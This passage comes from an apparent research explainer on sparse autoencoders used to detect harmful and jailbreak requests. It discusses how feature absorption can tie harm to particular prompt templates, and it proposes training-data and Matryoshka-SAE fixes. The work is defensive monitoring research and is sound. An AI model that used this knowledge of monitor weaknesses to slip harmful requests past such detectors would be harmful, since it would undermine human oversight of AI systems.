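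This is a prediction from the theory of absorption, and none of the repair experiments measured splitting on jailbreaks. Muhamed and colleagues did find that their specialised SAEs, trained with the ordinary loss, reconstructed the subject better than the general SAE but had features that were no easier to explain. They link this to earlier evidence that finer-grained features are harder to interpret. The tilted loss, which favours broader features, produced better explanations.

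A developer can, with little effort, add harmless requests in the same templates to the SAE's training data. The template then often appears without harm, and harm appears across many templates, so the sparsity penalty no longer favours combining the two into one feature. Adding harmful requests without a template would help for the same reason. A developer could also use a Matryoshka SAE, which tends to keep broad features.
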